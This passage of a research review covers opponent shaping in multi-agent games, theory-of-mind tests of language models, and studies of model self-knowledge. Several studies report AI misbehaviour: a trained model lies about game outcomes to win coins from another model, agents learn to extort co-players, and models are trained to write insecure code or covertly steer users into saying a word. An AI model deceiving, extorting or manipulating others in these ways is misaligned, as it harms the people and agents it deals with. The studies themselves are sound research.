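The reason is easier to see if mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, with cooperating still lowering a player's own payoff by 1 and raising the other's by 2. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates and never after it defects. A co-player that always cooperates gets 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2 per round, which is more than it would get from mutual defection, while the extortioner gets 1.4. Two such extortioners soon end up defecting every round. But each can gain by cooperating more, because the other rewards cooperation. If both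 raise their 60% to 100% and start by cooperating, each gets 1 per round.

Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another only when their group also included simple, short-sighted agents, which they extorted. In groups without simple agents, they kept defecting against one another, because none of them changed its weights during a series and so none could observe another learning.

The method also worked in a game where two agents pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a polluted river. Either agent can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents got simple learners to do more of the cleaning. Even so, the simple learners earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods. The learning-aware agents also shared the cleaning more evenly among themselves and zapped less.

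### Working out who the co-player is

These agents still had to watch a co-player retrain over many games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by using co-players that adapt within a single game. The agents were small neural networks with memory, and they played 100-round games with the payoffs in the extortion example. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. It had to work out which kind of co-player it faced from the moves alone, without changing its weights, which is known as in-context inference.

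Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. The other, predictive policy improvement, works in a cycle:

1. The network learns to predict whole games, including its own moves, its co-player's moves and its rewards.
2. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each option and shifts its predicted move toward the better option.
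3. It then retrains on the games played this way, so that its predictions of itself catch up with its improved behaviour.

This is a practical approximation of the embedded agents described earlier, because one network predicts both the agent and its co-player. The learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both training methods.

### From inference to extortion to cooperation

To find out why, the researchers recreated the process one stage at a time. They first trained an agent only against players with fixed strategies. Within a game, it learned to recognise how its co-player responded and to switch to the best reply. Such an agent adapts to its co-player within 100 rounds, while a simple learner takes many games to do so.

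The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent would adopt whichever reply earned it the most reward. Mutual cooperation would have earned the extortioners 1 per round. Those trained with actor-critic earned about 1.25, and those trained with predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9.

Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more within a game, and training then reinforced this across games. This last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic algorithm. Some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

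In the mixed population, every learning agent could be influenced within a game while also learning, across games, to influence others. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort their co-players at the start of a game, and cooperation between learning agents then rose as the game went on. The learning agents mostly defected against fixed players that did not reciprocate.

Agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers changed either of two parts of the setup. In one control, they told each agent at the start who its co-player was, by giving it either the fixed player's five probabilities or a signal that it was facing another learning agent. In the other, they removed the fixed players.

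The first control is more informative because it kept the same co-players. Agents with more information about their co-player cooperated less. An agent that knows it faces another learning agent can use a separate policy for that case. It doesn't need to test how the co-player responds, so its later moves need not depend on the co-player's early ones. Each agent then has little opportunity to shape the other, and both are back in the position of simple learners. The second control is harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement, because the researchers also replaced the games used for the network's initial training with random moves. But the actor-critic agents, which had no such initial training, also defected.

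### Learning how to learn

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to update an agent's policy after each match. They rewarded it for the agent's total payoff over 100 matches against a mixture of copies, simple learners and players that almost always made the same move. The network received the agent's games and payoffs, but not the co-player's policy or payoffs.

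In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple learner facing this agent ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. To test whether the agent's final policy alone could cause this, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match. The simple learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how the agent's policy changed over time. Copies of the agent reached 99.8% mutual cooperation, and agents from separate training runs also learned to cooperate.

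The results were worse in Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve but both do worst if neither does. Lee and colleagues' agent, which had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, played against agents that had trained only against simple learners. Both sides went straight and mostly crashed, since learning to exploit co-players that give way is poor preparation for meeting one that doesn't.

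### Opponent shaping with language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained to maximise their own rewards fall into the same trap as simple learners, despite starting out with cooperative habits from human text. They trained several models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, and the models ended up playing greedily in all three. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began with some cooperation and lost it. The researchers had removed the game's name and called the moves A and B, which is a useful precaution because *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" alone can make larger models cooperate almost every time.

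Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that is cheap enough for large networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage now + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × (co-player's advantage now)

where β sets the strength of the second part. When the agent has recently done well, training reinforces moves that help the co-player. When it has done badly, training reinforces moves that hurt the co-player. With this method, the model Qwen-2.5-7B learned to cooperate with copies and cooperators and to defect against defectors. When the researchers set β to zero, every run became greedy.

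In their most demanding game, two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand but 1 point to the other. Honest agents that give all the coins to the winner average 50 points each per round, while greedy agents average 27.5. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 when playing copies of themselves.

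Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort. The Qwen model learned to misstate which hand had won. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and ask for more coins, and the larger model accepted this. The training did not reward lying directly. When the researchers trained a model in the same way against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the model learned to cooperate because cooperation earned more reward.

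Language models can also shape another model's training. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of the small model gemma-2-2b. One, a simple learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games and saw a running count of past outcomes. The table gives the average reward per round after training. In the last column, the shaper's reward is listed first.

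| Game | Two simple learners | Shaper and simple learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gains most from mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if both choose "stag", but "hare" is safer. The shaper led its co-player to the better outcome in this game, but exploited it almost completely in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The exploited model got 0.10 per round, when it could have got about 1 by always defecting. A learner that still occasionally tried defecting should have discovered this, so the result probably depends on the exploited model having almost stopped exploring.

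Opponent shaping therefore works in language models trained for it, but not reliably. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight Qwen runs became greedy, and all three Olmo runs broke down. Their training also required access to the co-player's advantage estimates. None of these experiments tests Weis and colleagues' suggestion that varied co-players would be enough to make language models cooperate. Without added mechanisms to support cooperation, the current models tested in *CoopEval* (2026) defected throughout in social dilemmas.

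### Models of others that nobody asked for

Weis and colleagues' actor-critic agents come closest to the clear case of emergence that the earlier experiments lacked. Actor-critic training rewards an agent only for its score, whereas predictive policy improvement trains a network to predict its co-player. The actor-critic agents still learned to tell co-players apart and adapt to each. Lee and colleagues' agent is a weaker case because its network received a ready-made estimate of how often the co-player cooperated in each situation.

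The evidence from the actor-critic agents is behavioural. Nobody used a probe to look for information about the co-player inside the agents, or changed such information to see whether their moves changed. The agents also need not have inferred a belief or a desire, because choosing the best reply in this game only requires knowing how the co-player responds to each outcome.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) examines how a model forms its view of a co-player. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of opponent, each with a fixed strategy. Its instructions named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured which kind of opponent the model inferred it was facing and which move it favoured.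 Its view of the opponent usually settled before its choice of move, and changes in that view helped predict changes in the move it favoured. In one game, the researchers could read the word "exploit" from the model's internal activity 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it.

In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the language model had misidentified its opponent by the end of its reasoning, although in 94.6% of those rounds it had considered the right answer earlier. This was partly because its own defections had removed the evidence that tit-for-tat would return cooperation. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a player that always defects. The experiment shows that the language model uses a model of its opponent, but not that it developed one by playing games, since it had learned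 from human text.

Agents can influence one another more easily in small games. An agent sees every move its co-player makes, knows what the moves mean and can punish one player without harming anyone else. In a larger group, punishment also falls on bystanders, as in the public goods game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a version of Advantage Alignment that adds up the effects on every other agent, but an agent is harder to influence when many others are influencing it too.

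Co-players may also learn in ways that these methods don't anticipate. A LOLA agent predicts that its co-player will take a small step in the direction that most improves the co-player's payoff. The language-model agents in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) instead adapt by revising their own written skills, while their opponents adapt too. One revision can change an agent's whole strategy, and may come after a single encounter, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents had 100 rounds to work out whom they were facing.

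## Tests of whether language models track what others believe

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well on false-belief tests written for children. Nobody had trained the models for these tests, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections that soon followed. First, the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a model could have memorised them. Second, Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories sharply lowered the scores. For example, if the drawer and the toy box in the story about Murat's chocolate are made of glass, Murat can see where the chocolate is and will look in the toy box. A model that has only learned how such stories usually end will still answer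 "the drawer". *ToMBench* (2024) compares such a model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same broad set of tests. GPT-4 did about as well as people on tests of false belief but was worse at recognising when someone had accidentally made a tactless remark. Adults also sometimes failed on altered stories, so failing them doesn't by itself show that a model works differently from a person.

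### Where the scores stand

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the leading models now match people on many fixed tests. Simple questions about what someone has seen are no longer hard for them. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests models on stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion weights were unreliable or tended to name the last colour mentioned. Three models with about 7 billion weights answered correctly whichever painter came last, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

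More complicated stories are still a problem, at least for models from 2024. A program called ExploreToM generates stories in which characters come and go, talk to each other and move things, and it searches for the ones that models get wrong. On these stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B never was (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*). Because the stories were selected for their difficulty, these scores are a poor guide to how often the models fail on ordinary ones. Further training on ExploreToM stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so models can learn to overcome much of this difficulty.

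### Knowing what Mary knows

In all these tests, a model answers questions about a story in which it plays no part. An agent working with a partner has to notice for itself that the partner's knowledge matters, and then adjust its actions to what the partner knows.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested an intermediate step. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

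1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the smaller or older models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
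| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 | 40.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5 | 35.3 | 15.5 |

The scores for behaviour and judgement are mostly far below 50%, so the models weren't guessing. They usually answered as if Mary knew about the mould, much as a three-year-old says that Murat will look in the toy box. Yet most of them had correctly said that she didn't know. GPT-5 got more than 95% of the awareness questions right, but its score for predicting behaviour was at least 30% lower. o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, predicted behaviour best, with a score of 84.1%.

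Unclear stories probably explain little of the gap, because Gu and colleagues kept fewer than a third of their candidate stories, and only those that three annotators all judged valid in every respect. Some of the gap could still arise because people rarely mention mould in a two-sentence story unless it is going to matter.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent thinks or will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. In their example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A person who notices this will play paper, but a language model may correctly predict rock and then play scissors.

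Riemer and colleagues tested language models in simple games with very simple partners. Some models had good literal scores and poor functional ones, and others had the reverse. An agent can therefore play well without being able to describe its partner correctly. This is consistent with the previous section, where small networks learned to adapt to their co-players but couldn't describe anything.

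Elif Akata and colleagues found the same gap in a repeated coordination game in which each player prefers a different match. People usually take turns. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, even though it could predict the alternating pattern when asked. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

*MindGames*, by Jared Moore and colleagues (2025), tests whether a player can plan how to change someone else's mind. The player has to find out what a target knows and wants, and then persuade it to make a different choice. People did better than o1-preview at this, but o1-preview did better when the players received the target's preferences at the start. o1-preview therefore had more trouble finding out what the target wanted than planning how to persuade it.

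### Two tests in which models have to act

In the word game Decrypto, two partners share four secret words. One gives hints to help the other work out a code, while an opponent who doesn't know the words reads the same hints. A good hint depends on what the partner knows and the opponent doesn't. Andrei Lupu and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a test for language models. The models did worse than people and worse than simple programs that relied on how similar words are in meaning. The test also includes versions of classic psychology experiments. Models that reason at length did worse on these than older models that don't.

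The comparison with the simple programs raises a problem for using Decrypto as a test of theory of mind. Those programs do fairly well just by choosing suitable words, without modelling anyone's beliefs, so a language model that loses to them may simply be bad at choosing hints.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, placed teams of agents, mostly three per team, in a simulated 3D house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. In one task, for example, only one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs in and must tell the partner who will move it. The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it when everyone had all the information. This makes it unlikely that agents fail only because they can't find their way around or pick things up.

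Seven models attempted each task three times. Afterwards, the agents answered questions about what the others knew. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
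| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

None of the seven models completed any hard task on all three attempts, although they averaged 45% on the questions about those tasks. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

The standard tasks don't support this conclusion. On average, the seven models succeeded on about 19% of both the standard tasks and their questions, and the two Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. A program generated the hard tasks from examples, most of which earlier models had failed to complete. This selected for failures on the tasks but not on the questions, which explains some of the gap in the hard set. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 40 tasks in each set, and newer models may do better.

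Juneja and colleagues examined 40 individual failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet was the right one only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent that could send only one useful message first wrote to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent something irrelevant to the one it could. These mistakes resemble those in CooperBench, where coding agents often had the information they needed about a partner but still acted on wrong expectations.

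### Whether the ability is missing or unused

A model can fail a test of theory of mind for reasons that have little to do with understanding other minds. A child may fail a false-belief test because she misunderstands the question, and a language model may lose track of a long exchange or respond badly to the test's format. *FANToM* (2023) notes that models do better on theory of mind when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Steele and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text often failed to report the true state of the world, in this case a colour, when a story also contained a belief about it. The models tended to repeat the last colour mentioned, and a few examples in the prompt corrected this.

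A 2026 study by Gong and colleagues found that accuracy on three sets of theory-of-mind questions tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. An alternative to longer reasoning is to have the model propose several hypotheses about what a character thinks and then reweigh them based on what the character does, much as the Bayesian observer did with the student looking for a food truck. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models using this method reasoned more briefly than leading reasoning models and scored higher.

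They also suggest that models use what they can infer about other minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. This would explain why a model can say that Mary doesn't know about the mould and still predict that she will report it, since the question about what she will do doesn't mention what she knows. It would also explain why models make the opposite mistake of giving the false-belief answer when a story looks like a classic test but the character's belief is true.

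The EnactToM failures are harder to classify because the agents had to remember who knew what over many turns. Researchers could learn more by giving each agent an up-to-date table of what its partners know, as in SymmToM. If the agents then coordinated well, their main problem would have been keeping track of what others knew. If they still sent useless messages, the problem would be using that information, which would need a different solution.

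### Probes for other people's beliefs

In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of two models, each with about 7 billion weights, while the models read false-belief stories. One probe could detect where a character thought something was, and another could detect where it really was. Shifting the activity in the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes hadn't been trained on.

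The second probe reads what an all-knowing reader of the story would conclude, though researchers often describe it as reading the model's own belief. The experiment doesn't require the model to have a point of view of its own.

The first probe is also open to doubt, because a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the problem itself instead of reading the solution from the network. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that the representation of a character's belief was less stable than that of reality, and that irrelevant changes to the prompt could disrupt it. The representation of belief was more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

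Steele and colleagues show that a successful probe can be misleading. They gave a language model a story in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. A probe of the model's activity at each colour word perfectly distinguished the colour Anna believed the cup to be from its real colour. The researchers then identified the part of this activity that controlled which colour the model reported when asked about Anna. Replacing that part with the same part from another story changed the model's answers about reality almost as strongly as its answers about her belief. The distinction that the probe detected was therefore not in the part that determined the answer.

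### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole process from story to answer. Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B, which processes text through 80 layers. For each word, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention lets the model retrieve information from an earlier word's list when it processes a later word.

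In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model finds the answer in five steps:

1. It labels each item by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are the first person, the first object and the first drink. Carla, the cup and the coffee are the second of each.
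2. It copies the labels of the person and the object to the drink that goes with them. The word "coffee" now carries the labels "second person" and "second object", which work like an address.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last word before the answer.
4. Attention matches these labels to the address on "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
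5. A second search uses the label "second drink" to find the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, the correct answer is "unknown", because no drink is labeled with both "second person" and "first object".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. The model labels information so that it can find the relevant information after reading the question, without having to anticipate every possible question about the story.

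### Swapping the labels

The best evidence for these steps comes from replacing the model's activity on one story with its activity on another. Suppose the answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink, and the answer to the other story is "tea", the first drink. The researchers took the activity at the last word of the other story and put it in the same place in the original.

When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the word itself had already reached that position. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The five steps predict this answer, because at that stage the model has retrieved only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that had memorised answers, or had already retrieved the word "tea", would be unlikely to answer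 "beer".

Other swaps tested the earlier steps. When the researchers swapped the labels attached to the two drinks in layers 33 to 38, the model named the wrong drink.

When a story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model has to include the coffee in what Bob knows. It does this with another lookback, which connects the sentence about who can see whom to the question. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping the model's activity at only the sentence or only the question had little effect, but swapping it at both changed the answer. This suggests that the two places hold matching labels. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves the label of the person Bob is watching in this step, but they haven't established this.

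The same mechanism appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times the size of the main model. However, the prompts stated the rules for what each character could know, and the researchers used only examples that the models had answered correctly. When the stories about who could see whom had three characters instead of two, none of the three models could handle them reliably.

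The stories are also easier than Murat's because the characters may not know what is in a container, but they never hold a false belief about it. A system could answer every question just by recording who had filled or seen what. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in another set of stories that does include false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

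Sahin and colleagues looked at false beliefs more directly. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice will go to find it. They compared this with two tasks that involve nobody's beliefs:

- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Where does the picture show the truck?
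- A line of Python code makes a separate copy of a list, and a later line changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In the three tasks, Alice's belief, a photograph and a copy of a list go out of date when what they represent changes. Each task also has a version in which this doesn't happen, because Alice sees the truck move, the photographer takes the picture after the change, or the code gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

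Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920 attention heads, the small units that carry out attention. The researchers replaced the output of each head, one at a time. One group of heads, in the middle layers, registered whether the belief, picture or copy was out of date, and these were largely the same heads in all three tasks. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

Sahin and colleagues then took the pattern of activity that marks a photograph as outdated and added it to 22 of these heads while the model read a story about a belief. This moved the model's preference toward the other answer 111% as much as adding the pattern from the belief stories did. The pattern from the Python tasks moved it 75% as much. The patterns worked less well in the other direction. The belief pattern had only 36% as much effect on the Python tasks as the Python pattern did.

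One region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which researchers usually take as evidence that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such machinery in the language model, though they don't rule it out.

A general mechanism could still provide part of a theory of mind, so the model's success need not be an illusion. Someone who can tell that Alice's information is out of date can predict which street she will drive to. But understanding why she wants tacos, or what she might do to mislead a rival, takes more than noticing that her information is out of date.

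*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates other networks, reports attention heads that process people's stated beliefs in Pythia-1B, a small model trained only to predict text. As training went on, the model got better at handling these beliefs and the heads became more important. At least this basic part of belief tracking can therefore develop from training on text, before a model has interacted with another agent.

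### From stories to agents

Steele and colleagues also found that their models separate Anna's belief from reality at the end of the question, where one part of the model's activity selects the believed colour and a different part selects the true one. When they inserted the part that selects beliefs, a model that would have named the true colour named the believed colour instead. Removing this part from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

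This meets the strictest of the three standards of evidence, since a specific change inside the network produced a specific change in its answer. It also suggests an explanation for the SimpleToM results. When asked only what colour the cup was, with no mention of Anna or reality, the models usually gave the true colour. A question about what Mary will do next doesn't mention her beliefs either, so a model may answer it from the facts of the story even though it could have reported what she knows. Nobody has tested this explanation by making the same change while a model predicts Mary's behaviour.

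The evidence about agents that have to act is weaker. Decrypto and EnactToM measure only behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that changes a represented belief while a language-model agent is working with a partner, and they propose trying this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Researchers could also use EnactToM. They could find where an agent represents whether its partner knows the right cabinet, switch this from "knows" to "doesn't know", and see whether the agent sends the message. If its answers to questions about the partner changed but its messages didn't, the problem would be in how the agent uses its belief about the partner to decide what to do.

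## Tests of whether language models know themselves

Language models are trained on a lot of text about language models. A model that says it is a neural network built by OpenAI may be right, but it could have learned this from its training data or its instructions. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs questions that the model couldn't answer from either source.

Blandfort and Pawar compared models' forecasts about themselves with their forecasts about AI agents in general. Their comparison shows that general knowledge about AI can explain much of what a model predicts about itself. In one evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. It gave 0% for both itself and a capable AI assistant. The average behaviour of other models predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama's own forecast did, even when Llama saw the exact questions.

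Across all nine evaluations, models' forecasts of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04) when they had only a description of the situation. Giving them a record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same record. Blandfort and Pawar also found that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no more accurate about themselves than smaller models. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was on harmful behaviours, for which they gave rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave for AI agents in general.

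### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact better than an outside observer with the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for this by training both the model and the observer:

1. They recorded how Llama-3.1-70B responded to short prompts, such as a list of animals to continue.
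2. They trained Llama to answer hypothetical questions about its responses, such as what the second character would be.
3. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions and answers about Llama.
4. They tested both models on sets of prompts that neither had seen in training.

Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's responses correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

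A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do, but its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response. A model can't work out a whole story internally before it writes the first word of its answer.

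The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether Llama would give in to pushback. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Training in self-prediction didn't clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves either.

### The similarity objection

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are so different, not because Llama had access to its own internal states. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this difference by using 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random weights from which their training began.

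The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences, and they asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The models' answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The result was the same when the models chose the next word in a text, including in random strings of words with no correct continuation.

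The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. But Binder and colleagues didn't compare a model with a nearly identical one, so similarity could still explain some of their result.

Later studies are divided. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models could learn to explain their own internal processing better than other models could, including more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model predicted another model's behaviour better when given that model's own explanation of its answer than when given a third model's explanation. Some of this advantage may come from the explaining model seeing its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't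 reason in writing before they answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but found contrary evidence. Each model learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and the other model learned to predict those effects equally well. Larger models also mispredict how changes to a prompt will affect them. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a short false statement in the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

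Some apparent successes come from models reading their own output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting was. Another model reading the same sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that models can have privileged access to themselves on certain tasks, but not on all tasks and not reliably. The clearest successes come after training and concern short responses or internal processing, but agents mostly need to forecast how they will act over a long task or under pressure.

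### Describing a habit learned in training

In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to have a habit without describing it to them. They then asked the models about the habit, with no examples of it in the prompt. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, said that its code was insecure. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in open models with a very small change to a single layer. In one task, the model learned to steer a user into saying a secret word without saying the word itself.

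| Trained habit | What the researchers asked, for example | Answers that described the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Whether the model prefers risk or safety | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Whether its code is secure | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which word it wants the user to say | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Which word it wants the user to say | 56% |

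Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity could produce almost the same answers. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and adding one made models describe the other habit in only 10–22% of answers. The training therefore didn't give the models a general ability to observe their own behaviour.

This suggests a simpler explanation, that a constant push toward risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be true, but the model would have produced it without using any information about itself. Asking the same model what other people or other AI systems prefer would help test this. If it answered that they all prefer risk too, the pattern would concern risk in general rather than the model itself. Bozoukov and colleagues asked only about the model's own preferences.

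Song and colleagues offer another explanation for the result on insecure code. The models' original training data may already have linked such code with people's admissions that they had written it. But that wouldn't explain the results of an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Introspect?* Plunkett and colleagues trained models to sort items using randomly chosen weights for the items' features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them from text on the internet. They learned something specific to themselves, though they may have stored this knowledge during training instead of observing themselves as they answered.

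### When self-descriptions follow behaviour

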